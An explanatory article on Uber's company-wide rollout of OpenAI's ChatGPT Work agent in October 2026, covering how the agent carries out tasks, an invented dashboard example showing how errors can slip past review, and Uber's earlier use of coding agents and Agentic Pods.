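# Uber's rollout of the ChatGPT Work agent to more than 30,000 employees

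## What did Uber and OpenAI announce in October 2026?

On 22 October 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that Uber was giving all its employees access to ChatGPT Work, an AI agent for office tasks. OpenAI put their number at more than 30,000. Uber, which runs an online marketplace for car rides, meal deliveries and parcels, had first tested the agent in a pilot with 1,000 employees. The rollout started on the day of the announcement, within ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organisations.

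Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, described the rollout as a step towards giving everyone in the company the tools to innovate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, called it a big step in widening access to advanced AI. In the quotations in Infobae's *Uber les dio a sus 30.000 empleados acceso a un agente* (2026), neither man gave a figure for what the agent had done for the 1,000 people who already had it. OpenAI had launched the product fifteen weeks earlier, on 9 July.

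### What kind of tool this is

ChatGPT began as a chatbot, a program that answers questions a person types. It runs on a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text until it can predict how a text is likely to continue. The model predicts one token at a time, usually a short word or part of a longer one, and repeated predictions can produce an essay, a translation or working computer code. Suppliers of language models usually charge by the number of tokens that go in and come out, so a long task costs more than a short one.

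An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools, files and applications to take steps towards a goal. If an operations manager wants to know why cancellations rose in one city last week, a chatbot can suggest which figures to compare, while an agent with the right permissions can find the spreadsheet, make the comparison, put the charts into a presentation and draft an accompanying message. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies* lists the intended output as finished documents, spreadsheets, presentations, reports and websites. To produce these, the agent needs access to a company's information, and OpenAI named Google Drive, Gmail, Google Calendar and the messaging application Slack among the tools ChatGPT Work connects to.

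OpenAI markets the agent for "knowledge work", which means office work with information, such as analysis, planning, writing and reporting. Uber's staff already used ChatGPT for this kind of work. In an earlier customer profile of Uber, OpenAI described the use of ChatGPT Enterprise in its marketing, data science, product and engineering departments. In October, Uber added an agent that can act in other applications and gave all staff access.

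### The pilot with 1,000 employees

Most of the public detail on the pilot comes from Sumanth Sukumar, Uber's vice president of engineering, who gave an interview to the technology news site TechCrunch. According to the summary in UA.News' *Uber gives ChatGPT Work to all 30,000 employees*, the participants came from finance, operations and product, and about 80% of early users were not engineers.

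Sukumar gave a few examples of how employees used the agent. Some analysed complex operational data to find trends and draft recommendations. Others adapted training material to different markets and languages, a large and tedious job for a company in more than 70 countries. Employees also built their own interactive dashboards, which gather the figures they need to manage the day's work. These uses are plausible and are ordinary office work. But Sukumar, an executive, chose the examples for a launch interview, and he did not say how common each use was or how often the output needed correction.

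Tech Times UK's *Uber Rolls Out ChatGPT Work to More Than 30,000 Employees* (2026) took the 80% figure as a hint that interest in workplace agents extends beyond technical staff. That may well be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it. If Uber recruited the pilot from finance, operations and product, most participants were bound to be non-engineers, and the engineers had a different OpenAI tool for their main task anyway. Judging demand would require knowing how many people of each kind Uber invited and how many of those returned to the agent after the first week. Pplware's *Uber coloca 30 mil funcionários a trabalhar com o ChatGPT Work* goes further and calls the preliminary results encouraging, citing the same 80%, but that figure describes who used the agent, not what they achieved with it. It is also unclear whether the share applies to all 1,000 participants, which would mean about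 800 people, or only to those who became active users.

The dates of the pilot are uncertain too. Pplware places it at the start of the year, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July. Uber may have had an early version, or the phrase may be a loose translation of "earlier this year". The timing matters a little because some of what Uber learned from the pilot may have come from an older model than the one its staff now use. ChatGPT Work launched on GPT-5.6, and Uber's employees now get GPT-6.1 Sol by default, which OpenAI describes as a balance between performance and cost.

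### What employees get besides access

Uber is supporting the rollout with an internal library of AI skills, a set of approved integrations and dedicated training, Tech Times UK reports. A skill is a reusable set of instructions an agent follows to do a particular task. For example, a finance analyst who has worked out a good procedure for a monthly report can share it with colleagues as a skill. Integrations let the agent read from or act in other applications. Since Uber approves the integrations, employees presumably can connect the agent only to applications the company allows.

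Uber is giving the agent to teams in operations, finance, marketing and product, among others. Software engineers will keep writing code with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They presumably also have ChatGPT Work, since OpenAI's wording covers all employees and engineers write plans and attend meetings too.

Sukumar said Uber wants to put powerful tools in everyone's hands and give teams room to experiment, so it gave employees the agent without a list of jobs for it to do. The company will then look at how people use the agent, which workflows they develop and whether these help them work more effectively, and use the findings to decide what to do next. Pplware concludes that Uber does not yet have a fully worked-out strategy, which seems fair. The approach is still a defensible way to introduce a general-purpose tool, since the people who do a job usually know best which parts of it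 are drudgery. (Uber had also tried a more directed method, sending AI engineers into departments for two weeks at a time.) But once everyone has the agent, Uber will have no similar employees without it to compare them with, so the agent's effect will be hard to measure unless Uber staggers the rollout or kept good records from before.

### Who counts as an employee

The October rollout is for employees, so it does not include Uber's drivers and couriers, whom the company treats as independent contractors. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) put the number of drivers and couriers at 10 million across 15,000 cities, or roughly 300 for every member of the corporate staff. Uber's own product has an assistant for drivers that uses OpenAI's technology to help them increase their earnings.

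The employment status of Uber's drivers and couriers has long been disputed. Fortune (2023) reported that a California appeals court had upheld the classification of drivers as contractors, which relieves Uber of paying for their unemployment insurance, health insurance and business expenses. *Note 14* in Uber's 2025 accounts states that several Swiss authorities regard drivers or couriers as its employees for social security or labour purposes, and that Uber is challenging their decisions. The legal distinction between these workers and Uber's employees is therefore firmer in some countries than in others, though nothing suggests that a Swiss courier reclassified as an employee would receive a ChatGPT Work account.

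The corporate staff keep the marketplace running from offices. They write and maintain the software, set prices and incentives, manage relations with restaurants and shops, answer complaints, run marketing campaigns, close the books and hire other staff. Nairametrics' *Uber to cut 3,300 jobs globally in major restructuring* (2026) mentions, for instance, three operations teams in the delivery business alone, one each for restaurants, retail and direct delivery, which Uber is now merging. Much of this work involves gathering figures from several places and explaining them to someone else, and OpenAI is aiming the agent at those tasks.

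### How many people is "more than 30,000"?

OpenAI's figure of more than 30,000 employees is a minimum, but several outlets reported it as an exact total. Infobae and UA.News both say Uber is giving the agent to "all 30,000" employees. Uber's own filings suggest its workforce is larger than that.

The company had about 34,000 employees at the end of 2025, according to the annual report that Mint's *Uber layoffs* cites. By 30 June 2026 it had about 36,600, a figure that Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026) takes from a later filing. So Uber added some 2,600 people in half a year. Then, on 2 September, it announced that it would cut about 3,300 jobs, or roughly 10% of the workforce, in a restructuring. Starting from the June count:

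36,600 − 3,300 = 33,300

That loosely agrees with "more than 30,000". The first sum is a better estimate than the one that starts from the end of 2025, which gives 34,000 − 3,300 = 30,700. That figure is closer to OpenAI's phrase, but it leaves out Uber's net hiring in the first half of 2026.

The percentages do not quite match either. A cut of 3,300 is 9.0% of the June workforce and 9.7% of the workforce at the end of 2025, while a full 10% of the June figure would be 3,660 people and would leave 32,940. Rounding could explain the gap of 360, but Uber's payroll may also have shrunk between June and September. HCAMag's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service staff to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026) reports that Uber made that cut on 22 July. Without the size of the department, nobody outside the company can calculate how many people to subtract from the June count.

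The total is uncertain for other reasons too. The 3,300 job cuts were planned, and some of the affected employees may still have been on the payroll on 22 October, working out a notice period. Uber said it would reduce its management ranks by about 20% but move some managers into jobs without subordinates, so the number of management posts cut will differ from the number of people who leave. It announced on the same day that it would wind down its operations in Nigeria, and it is unclear whether those staff are among the 3,300. Resignations and continued hiring also affect the total. A reasonable guess is that Uber had around 33,000 employees at the time of the rollout, give or take perhaps a thousand or more.

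Uber probably did give access to "all" its employees and used "more than 30,000" as a cautious round number. But if it had 33,000 employees and the number of accounts is nearer to 30,500, a couple of thousand employees do not have one, perhaps because of where they work or because they were about to leave.

### First at Uber

OpenAI described the rollout as Uber's "first company-wide deployment of an agentic platform tailored for knowledge work". The claim is limited to Uber, to deployments across the whole company, and to office work as distinct from programming, where Uber's engineers already used agents heavily. OpenAI would have had trouble claiming a world first. When it launched ChatGPT Work in July, it reported that nearly 100% of its own teams, including finance and sales, were using ChatGPT Work and Codex. It had also announced an earlier large deployment of ChatGPT and Codex at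 the electronics maker Samsung, which the head of OpenAI's Korean business called historic.

A more important limitation is that the 30,000 figure counts everyone who is being given access to the agent, including employees who never open it or try it only once. Large companies routinely buy software for everyone and find that only a minority use it seriously. The announcement doesn't indicate whether this will happen at Uber. Judging that would require knowing how many employees use the agent each week and for what, and Uber has said only that it will track this.

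### What the companies did not disclose

Neither company has revealed what the rollout costs, as Infobae and UA.News both note. They also have not said whether Uber pays a fixed sum per employee, pays by the token or combines the two. The pricing method makes a large difference for an agent that can work on one task for hours. The press accounts do not give the contract's length either, so it is unclear whether Uber has committed for years or can leave after a trial period.

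The public knows the pilot's size, the departments involved, the share of participants who were non-engineers and a few of the uses, but not how Uber chose the 1,000 participants, how long they had the agent, how many still used it at the end, how much time it saved them or how often it made mistakes. Uber presumably liked the results, since it extended the agent to everyone, but a company can make such a decision for other reasons, such as a good price or a wish not to fall behind.

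Uber also did not publish any targets. It did not say what share of staff it expects to use the agent by a given date, how much time or money it hopes to save, or what result it would consider a failure. This follows from the decision to let teams find their own uses, but it also means that Uber could later call almost any outcome a success. Uber and OpenAI have promised to share more about adoption and results as the rollout proceeds, though Infobae's account of the promise gives no date.

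## How does ChatGPT Work carry out a task?

Uber has not described how it configured the agent, so this section relies on OpenAI's documentation and on accounts from outsiders who tried the product. The most detailed outside account is Shlok's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (2026). Shlok, who writes about the memory systems of AI products, spent a few days exploring how the agent works, with help from Codex, about three weeks after the launch. The technical figures are for consumer subscriptions, so some details may differ in Uber's Enterprise version.

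A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, called a harness, that gives the model a list of tools, such as a search of the user's email or a command that runs code. When the model writes a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model produces a finished result or a question for the user.

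ChatGPT Work runs on the harness that OpenAI built for Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, said Codex had become very general and was no longer specific to code (Nolan, *OpenAI's new 'super app' boss hopes to persuade users*, 2026). He also conceded that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf, came too early for the models then available. Another predecessor, Agent Mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser, tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

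Long tasks are hard for agents because each step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never repairs a mistake, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A good agent succeeds more often by noticing errors and trying again. OpenAI now promises that ChatGPT Work can work on a project for hours.

### The goal and the plan

A task begins when the user selects Work in ChatGPT and describes the result they want. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, a help article, advises users to add any relevant files, the constraints, and the criteria for reviewing the result. The agent then breaks the project into smaller steps and works through them, while the user can follow its progress, answer questions and change its direction. There is also a Plan mode, in which the agent first submits a strategy for approval, as Zapier explains in its guide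 to the product. (Zapier sells software that links applications, including a plugin for ChatGPT, so it has an interest in the agent's success.)

The agent usually has some background before it starts a task. Shlok found that, for each new task, ChatGPT gives the agent a profile of the user, compiled from earlier conversations, and a compressed summary of recent tasks and files. The agent can also search old conversations with a dedicated tool. The model now used for most tasks can take in 500,000 tokens at once, about the length of two or three long novels.

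### Connected applications and a computer in the cloud

The agent connects to other applications through plugins. A plugin typically gives the model a set of narrow operations, such as searching messages or sending an email. It may also contain skills, which are instructions for combining these operations. OpenAI's sales plugin, for instance, had 20 skills covering 29 applications when Shlok looked at it. The user can type "@" and an application's name to choose a particular source, or let the agent choose.

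The agent processes files and data on its own computer in OpenAI's data centres. On the Pro subscription, Shlok found that this was an isolated virtual machine with 8 processors, 20 gigabytes of memory and a 64-gigabyte disk. Each task gets a working folder there, where the agent can copy files, install software and write scripts. Scripts are useful for tasks with numbers because a language model may well make a mistake if it adds up a long column by predicting the next token. A script written by the model will add up the column exactly, although the model may have written it to add up the wrong column.

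The agent also controls a Chrome browser that OpenAI runs on a separate machine. The agent can click, type, scroll and fill in forms. The user can take over to enter a password, which stays hidden from the agent. On the web and the desktop, the user can retrace what the agent did using a timeline of the browser's past states.

### Output, approval and correction

The agent mostly reads and drafts until it has finished the file or web application, which the user can open and edit. If the task includes a step that affects other people, such as sending a message, the agent can stop and ask for approval first.

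OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* gives the example of scheduling a meeting. The user asks the agent to find the latest email about a project, check the calendar, suggest a half-hour slot before Friday, and show everything to the user before creating the event. The agent drafts the title, attendees, time and agenda, and the user compares them with the original email before letting the agent create the event. The user's settings and the company's administrators also help determine when the agent asks for approval.

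The user corrects the agent by replying in the same task. The working folder is still there, so the agent can edit the existing file instead of starting again.

### Scheduled Tasks, skills and Sites

ChatGPT Work handles recurring work through Scheduled Tasks, which start the agent without a new request from the user. They can run once, repeat at fixed times, watch for a change, or react to an event such as a new email or Slack message. Enterprise administrators have to enable event-driven tasks. Some scheduled tasks start a new conversation for each run, while others continue an existing one and keep its context. In late September, OpenAI added team tasks for Enterprise customers, which let several colleagues maintain the same recurring job so that it does not depend on one person.

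OpenAI recommends making a skill by doing the task once, correcting the result until it is right, and then asking the agent to save the procedure with any reference material and examples. *ChatGPT Work for business operations teams* (Stegall, 2026), a guide on OpenAI's training site, recommends keeping the template, checks and approval rules in the skill but removing the old data and recommendation. Otherwise, the agent could carry outdated material into a new report.

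Sites are interactive web pages that the agent builds and OpenAI hosts, such as dashboards, project trackers and internal portals. In July, a Site could not connect directly to live data, and OpenAI told users to gather updates with a separate automation and then refresh the page. Since 29 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), Enterprise staff can build private Sites that read from connected applications, if their administrators allow it. Each visitor approves read-only access to their own accounts, so two people may see different data on the same page. A week before Uber's rollout, OpenAI began a preview in which administrators could review who may create and share Sites before enabling the feature for members. Uber's staff may therefore not all have had Sites on the first day.

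### An illustration: late deliveries in three cities

The following example is invented, and none of its details come from Uber. Neither Uber nor OpenAI has said whether the agent can read Uber's delivery records.

An operations manager oversees food deliveries in Lisbon, Leeds and Denver. She asks ChatGPT Work for a dashboard that shows what share of last week's deliveries arrived late in each city, with notes on possible causes. She uploads a list of each city's postal districts. She also asks for a short summary for her team's Slack channel and tells the agent not to post it until she approves it.

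The agent starts by looking for a definition of "late". In Google Drive it finds a document that sets the limit at more than ten minutes after the promised time. It then reads last week's completed deliveries from the company's database through a plugin, and searches Slack for incidents, where it finds messages about a snowstorm in Denver on Thursday. Next it writes a script that assigns each delivery to a city, subtracts the promised time from the arrival time and counts the deliveries over the limit:

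| City | Completed deliveries | Late deliveries | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 12,000 | 960 | 8.0% |
| Leeds | 8,000 | 720 | 9.0% |
| Denver | 20,000 | 2,400 | 12.0% |
| All three | 40,000 | 4,080 | 10.2% |

The overall share is 4,080 ÷ 40,000 = 10.2%. Averaging the three percentages would give 9.7%, which is too low because Denver accounts for half the deliveries and should count for half of the result.

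The agent puts the table and a chart of daily figures on a Site and drafts the Slack message, attributing Denver's delays to the storm. The manager objects that nobody has tested this, so the agent rewrites the message to say that the storm may have contributed. She rereads it, checks the channel and approves the post. She then schedules the same work for every Monday at 7.30, still requiring her approval before anything goes to Slack, and saves the method as a skill for colleagues in other cities.

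The agent could use the wrong column for the promised time, and the error could go unnoticed because the arithmetic would still be correct and the dashboard would look normal. Suppose one column holds the time the customer first saw and another holds the latest estimate, which the app pushes back when a courier is delayed. If the script uses the latest estimate, it will count many late deliveries as on time. Denver's late deliveries might drop from 2,400 to 1,500, or 7.5% of deliveries, moving it from the worst of the three cities to the best.

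The list of postal districts can also cause errors. Shlok found that ChatGPT keeps two copies of an uploaded file, one in the task's working folder and one in the user's library, and does not synchronise them. If a colleague adds a new Leeds district to the library copy and the Monday run resumes the original conversation, the agent may keep reading the old list. If it does, and the new district has 1,000 deliveries a week, of which 180 are late, the dashboard would show 9.0% for Leeds instead of the correct 900 ÷ 9,000 = 10.0%.

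The manager would probably miss both mistakes at the approval step, because the message agrees with the dashboard. To catch them, she would have to ask which column and which version of the list the agent used. Stegall recommends this kind of check, tracing at least one important claim back to the source records before anyone acts on it.

### What the desktop version adds

On the web and on phones, ChatGPT Work runs only in the cloud. The desktop application can also run tasks on the user's computer, where the agent can open files and folders with permission. The application has a built-in browser and a feature called Computer Use, which lets the agent click, type and move files in desktop programs. This helps with older software that has no plugin. OpenAI may still store messages and task context from local work in the cloud, so that work is not fully private.

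The local and cloud versions are easy to confuse. Zapier quotes software developer Simon Willison calling the arrangement "spectacularly unintuitive". A local task does not appear on the user's phone, and it could not be moved to the cloud when Shlok tested the product. Companies can enable local and cloud work separately, and Uber has not said which it allows.

### How it differs from Chat and Codex

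The ordinary Chat mode can also use plugins to access company data, but Work does more with that data. Stegall's guide demonstrates this with records from a fictional company preparing a product launch. Asked in Chat what was limiting production, ChatGPT named retail packaging and cited a source. Work compared several sets of records and found that one listed packaging as the constraint, while another marked it as ready and left its stock figures blank. Work then built a four-tab spreadsheet showing the contradiction, and drafted a message for the team.

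This demonstration is OpenAI's own, and the request told the agent to separate confirmed facts from assumptions. Without that instruction, a user may get a tidier spreadsheet that mixes assumptions with facts. Chat is the better choice for a single question, because longer tasks use more time and more of the customer's allowance.

Codex is much closer to Work. Shlok describes the local version of Work as essentially Codex without the displays that would put off non-programmers. Codex still has its own view in the desktop application, with tools for running tests, reviewing changes and managing code repositories.

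In November 2026, OpenAI told users by email that it would merge Chat and Work in the desktop application, starting with a small group who would give feedback, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI to merge ChatGPT’s Chat, Work tabs in desktop app* reports. Codex will stay separate. OpenAI has not said when everyone will get the combined version, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*. Uber's staff would no longer need to choose a mode in advance, but they might find it harder to tell when a question has turned into a task that acts on other applications.

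### The models behind the agent

OpenAI has replaced the model inside the harness several times, and the harness stays largely the same each time. ChatGPT Work launched in July on the GPT-5.6 family. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna arrived on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later. Infobae reported that GPT-6.1 Sol was the default model at Uber's rollout. Enterprise administrators have to enable that model, so Uber had presumably done so by 22 October. On 26 October OpenAI began to add GPT-6.1 Terra, without changing the default settings for Enterprise customers.

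OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as slightly less capable than GPT-6 Astra, the most capable in that range, at a fifth of the price per token. In a test of operating a computer, it scored seven percentage points higher than GPT-6 Sol and came within 2.1 points of Astra, according to Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance*. At the low reasoning setting, its rate of factual errors fell from 11.4% to 7.7% on questions that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty. The rate in everyday office work is probably lower, but even a low rate would produce regular mistakes across 30,000 employees.

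### What reviewers found

Shlok called ChatGPT Work impressive and underrated. The agent noticed an upcoming call in the calendar, offered to prepare for it, and produced a brief that Shlok had not thought to ask for. However, Amazon's US site rejected the agent's cloud browser, and Google Photos repeatedly timed out in it when Shlok asked the agent to copy an album. Both tasks worked when the agent ran on Shlok's own computer.

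The agent was also poor at finding plugins the user had not installed. When asked for flights and hotels, it searched the web instead of using any of several travel plugins in OpenAI's directory, and it did not offer the Expedia plugin even when Shlok named the company. This contradicts OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), in which the company promised that ChatGPT could suggest relevant plugins. The problem should matter less at Uber, where administrators can install approved plugins for everyone.

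Other reviews are lighter. A TechRadar journalist tried the agent on household chores in *I gave ChatGPT’s new Work mode my most annoying life-admin tasks* and got three good suggestions for an anniversary dinner. The journalist also wrote that ChatGPT cannot host a website, although OpenAI had launched Sites as a public beta alongside the agent. Zapier found that the quality of results varied a little between tasks but considered the product well past a technical demonstration. It also reported that the browser could not log in to any website, whereas Shlok had used it to sign in to Google. They may have used different versions.

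These reviewers each tried a handful of tasks, mostly on personal accounts. None gave the agent a large set of office tasks with known answers and counted its mistakes, the test that would matter most for the dashboard in Lisbon, Leeds and Denver.

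## What had Uber done with AI agents before the rollout?

Uber had used AI agents for about a year and a half before October 2026, mostly to write software. Staff outside engineering had chatbots early on but got agents later and piecemeal. The most ambitious attempt was a series of two-week projects called Agentic Pods, in which some of Uber's best AI engineers sat beside people in departments such as finance and marketing and rebuilt part of their work.

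### ChatGPT, Cursor and Claude Code

Four Uber departments were already using ChatGPT Enterprise by February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Uber enables outstanding on-demand experiences with AI* (2025), although Infobae dates the companies' relationship to May 2026. OpenAI's models also powered Uber's customer service platform and its assistants for drivers and couriers. Jai Malkani, who was in charge of product for customer support, described software that summarised conversations for support staff, suggested replies and turned complicated policies into routines they could follow.

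Senior managers used chatbots in their own work. According to Exame's *O chefe de produto da Uber já usa inteligência artificial* (2025), Sachin Kansal, Uber's chief product officer, gave ChatGPT and Google's Gemini 50- to 100-page reports that he said he would never have time to read.

Agents arrived first in programming, which suits them unusually well. An agent can find some of its own mistakes by running the program, which it can't do with a draft marketing plan, and engineers already reviewed each other's changes. *Agentic SDLC at Uber*, a conference talk by Medisetty and Huda (2026), described an agent that starts the app in a simulator, takes a screenshot and compares it with the intended design before a person looks at the code.

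By May 2025, Uber's engineers were using Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Naga, the chief technology officer, told Business Standard that month that it helped them "develop in an agentic way". Futuriom's *Enterprise AI Profile* (2026) dates the rollout of Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code to Uber's engineering organisation to December 2025. Both dates can be right if the December rollout extended Cursor to engineers who did not yet have it. Engineers took up the tools so quickly that Uber used up the year's budget for AI coding by the end of April.

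Claude Code remained important afterwards. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026), published by an Uber engineer in August 2026, reported measurements from Claude Code sessions and described a dashboard that warns engineers when they use Opus, one of Anthropic's expensive models, for work that the cheaper Sonnet could do. OpenAI's October announcement mentioned only Codex as the engineers' tool, but OpenAI would naturally focus on its own product, so this is no reason to think that Uber had dropped Anthropic.

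### How many engineers use AI

By spring 2026, 95% of Uber's engineers used AI tools every month, according to Futuriom. In early July, Naga put the share at 99% in a post read out in The AI Daily Brief's *How to Help People Thrive with AI* (2026). With the share so close to 100%, this measure can show little further growth in use, because it counts an engineer who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as one who runs several agents all day.

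ZenML's *Building Internal AI Agent Infrastructure for Software Development at Scale* (2026) reports that 84% of Uber's developers used agents. Futuriom gives the same figure for March and 32% for February, which would be a very large rise for one month. The real rise was probably slower, because the 84% refers to "agentic coding users", which may well be a broader category than the one used for the 32%.

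The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says in its account of a talk by Uber staff that 95% of the company's engineers use Minion, an agent that Uber built itself. This figure has probably been confused with the share of engineers who used any AI tool in a month, which was also 95%.

### How much of the code agents write

Published figures for the share of Uber's code produced with AI range from 10% to over 70%, mostly because they count different things. Uber's engineers submit their work as pull requests, which are sets of edits that colleagues review before they become part of the company's main code.

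The low figure comes from Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who said on an earnings call in May 2026 that autonomous agents built about 10% of the company's committed code (Fortune, 2026). An autonomous agent here takes an instruction and returns finished work. Minion is the main example. According to ShiftMag's *How Uber Engineers Use AI Agents*, an engineer sends it a prompt from the web, Slack or the command line, and a few minutes later gets a Slack message that a pull request is ready. Port's *Inside the Software Factory* puts Minion's share of production pull requests at 11% in May and about 15% in October, which fits Khosrowshahi's number well.

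The high figure includes pull requests made with agents that work alongside an engineer. Naga in July and Medisetty in August both wrote that more than 70% of pull requests are "attributed to local or cloud agents". A local agent runs on the engineer's own machine, usually with the engineer directing it. If an engineer fixes a fault by hand and asks Claude Code to write the test, her pull request may count towards the 70% but would not count towards the 10%. If she hands the whole job to Minion, it should count towards both. Uber has not said how much of the work an agent must do for a pull request to count.

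The wording has changed in the retelling. Medisetty and Huda said that the pull requests "involve" agents, which is the weakest and perhaps the safest wording. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) described agents as responsible for them, which suggests that the engineers did little.

Other published percentages measure different things. ZenML reports that AI generates 65–72% of the code in engineers' editors, which is a share of the text typed rather than of pull requests. ShiftMag reports another 70% figure, the share of the first tasks given to agents that were routine maintenance. A 25% figure has also circulated, but it has no clear origin or definition, so it is impossible to tell whether it contradicts the others.

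None of these shares measures whether the software got better. According to Medisetty and Huda, lines of code per engineer doubled in a year, and agents helped with more than 250 migrations, which are large mechanical changes such as moving many programs to a new version of a component. That help saves engineers tedious work, but twice the code can also mean twice as much to test and maintain. In the same talk, Medisetty and Huda described the resulting shortages of computing capacity for tests, room to run experiments on users, and people to decide whether a feature is worth having.

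### Thousands of skills

Uber's engineers had built more than 2,500 agent skills by early July and more than 3,600 by 27 August. These skills cover software development, from planning to fixing faults, and few are likely to help an accountant.

Uber's agents ran skills more than 20,000 times a day when there were 2,500 skills and more than 30,000 times a day when there were 3,600. Use therefore kept pace with the growing library, at an average of about eight runs per skill per day, although that average could hide a few very popular skills and many that nobody uses. Medisetty and Huda acknowledged that engineers had duplicated each other's skills, struggled to find existing ones and produced uneven quality. Uber responded with an internal marketplace that checks skills before agents get them. Presumably, the skill library that now accompanies ChatGPT Work will have the same problems, and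 the people writing its skills will have less practice giving instructions to a machine.

### Agents reach other departments

Medisetty reported that the number of Uber employees who used any agent in a given week grew sevenfold from February to August 2026, and their weekly requests grew 9.4-fold. Weekly requests per user rose by about a third (9.4 ÷ 7 = 1.34). Uber included both engineers and non-engineers in the user count, and counted each person once even if they used several tools.

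Medisetty gave no absolute numbers, but sevenfold growth is hard to achieve among engineers alone. Uber has more than 5,000 engineers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. If 1,000 people had used agents each week in February, 7,000 would have used them each week by August, and many of those would probably have worked outside engineering. Khosrowshahi said in May that the legal and marketing teams were also taking up the tools, though he was speaking loosely and added that AI was creating "employees with superpowers".

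One of the tools open to other staff was Cortana, an internal assistant with the same name as Microsoft's old one. An employee can ask it in Slack how many trips in India passengers pay for in cash, and it finds the data and works out the answer. Teams can give it their own instructions and skills and add the customised version to a Slack channel. Medisetty and Huda reported more than 20,000 Cortana sessions a day and 300 customised versions in one month. In a demonstration, they also showed how it might help develop a feature that guides passengers away from the crowd at a World Cup stadium. Cortana researches earlier events, drafts two designs and plans an experiment to compare them, and then Minion writes the code. They did not report that Uber had launched the feature.

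Cortana overlaps considerably with ChatGPT Work, so OpenAI's description of the October rollout as Uber's first company-wide deployment of its kind seems slightly overstated. The description could still be accurate if Cortana was not available to everyone, or if OpenAI does not count an assistant that mostly answers questions as a platform for office work. Uber also had a tool that let employees build agents without writing code.

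Uber also used an agent from the software company Salesforce. Salesforce's *Uber lifts email conversion rates by 60%* says the agent emails nearly every business customer who shows interest in Uber's corporate service, up to 12,000 a month. The 60% figure comes from Salesforce's own advertising. Without the starting rate, it could mean a rise from 10% to 16% or from 1% to 1.6%.

### Frontier and the products of May 2026

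On 5 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) named Uber among the first six companies to adopt Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage their own agents. Frontier connects agents to a company's databases and internal applications, and gives each agent an identity with its own permissions. Customers have to do more work than with ChatGPT Work, because they must decide what each agent is for and set it up. OpenAI quoted praise from an executive at the insurer State Farm but nothing from Uber. It also did not say how Uber planned to use Frontier, so Uber's adoption could have been anything from a small trial to the basis of several working agents.

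The next joint announcement, on 6 May, was about drivers and passengers. Uber Assistant answers drivers' questions, such as whether the airport is worth the trip or why today's earnings look different. It sends each question to a specialised system, using small, fast models for simple sorting and larger ones for harder reasoning. A filter called AI Guard screens inputs and outputs. By then, hundreds of thousands of drivers in the United States had access to a test version. OpenAI reported that new drivers learned the job faster and that experienced drivers kept using the assistant, but it did not say whether any of them earned more.

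The other product was voice booking, which Uber was about to introduce. A passenger can tell the app that six people with five suitcases need to get to the airport, and the app suggests a large enough car.

These products gave Uber practice with OpenAI's models on a large scale, although none of them provided an agent for office workers. The work also involved staff outside engineering, with legal and operations employees helping to set limits on what the models could say and to test the answers.

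### How an Agentic Pod worked

In his July post, Naga described the pods as a way to take agents "beyond engineering" to finance, legal, operations, marketing, customer support, human resources and procurement. Work in these departments often involves dozens of systems and many small judgements, and he argued that process diagrams and documentation do not capture how people really do it.

Uber's experience with its own data supports him. Medisetty compared two attempts by the same model to answer one question about company data. With a map of Uber's systems and of how people had used them, the agent found a table that more than 50 analysts relied on and answered correctly in 38 seconds. Without the map, it searched for 20 minutes and wrongly concluded that nobody could query the data. This is a single example that Uber chose to publish, but it illustrates the problem well, because the agent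 lacked knowledge that any of those analysts could have supplied.

For the pods, Uber picked about 30 of its engineers who were most proficient with AI and also knew its internal systems well. It paired each with an expert from a business department and gave every pod ten working days:

| Days | What the pod did |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The engineer watched the expert work, wrote down each step and asked questions |
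| 3 | The pod chose what to automate, according to scale, repetition, business impact and available data |
| 4–5 | The engineer built a working agent beside the person who does the job |
| 6–9 | Several colleagues with the same job tried the agent |
| 10 | The pod put the agent into use |

Testing is the longest stage, at four days. That is sensible because an agent built around one person's habits may fail for a colleague who keeps her figures in a different spreadsheet. The pods were supposed to find out whether the agent worked for others and whether it made their jobs better.

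Uber ran 16 pods in 16 business functions within two months. Naga's main conclusion was that the largest gains came from redesigning a whole workflow, and rarely from automating a single task. For example, once an agent prepares a report from start to finish, a department may no longer need two of the people who approved intermediate versions, or their approval software.

### The results Uber claims

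Naga published four results. One was that self-service automation replaced 9,000 manually built workflows in customer support. The other three were large reductions in time, though their size depends partly on what he meant by "a day".

| Work | Before | After | Speed-up, 8-hour days | Speed-up, 24-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital allocation across 150 cities | 15 hours | 30 minutes | 30 times | 30 times |
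| Financial pacing reports | 2 days | 10 minutes | 96 times | 288 times |
| Quality checks on marketing web pages | 2 weeks | 50 minutes | 96 times | 403 times |

State of AI's *Uber's "Agentic Pods" Show What Happens When AI Moves Beyond Engineering* (2026) and Alec's newsletter *AIWA "The One Thing" #27* appeared within days and give the same numbers as the podcast, so Naga almost certainly published the numbers in this form. None of the three sources contains its own evidence.

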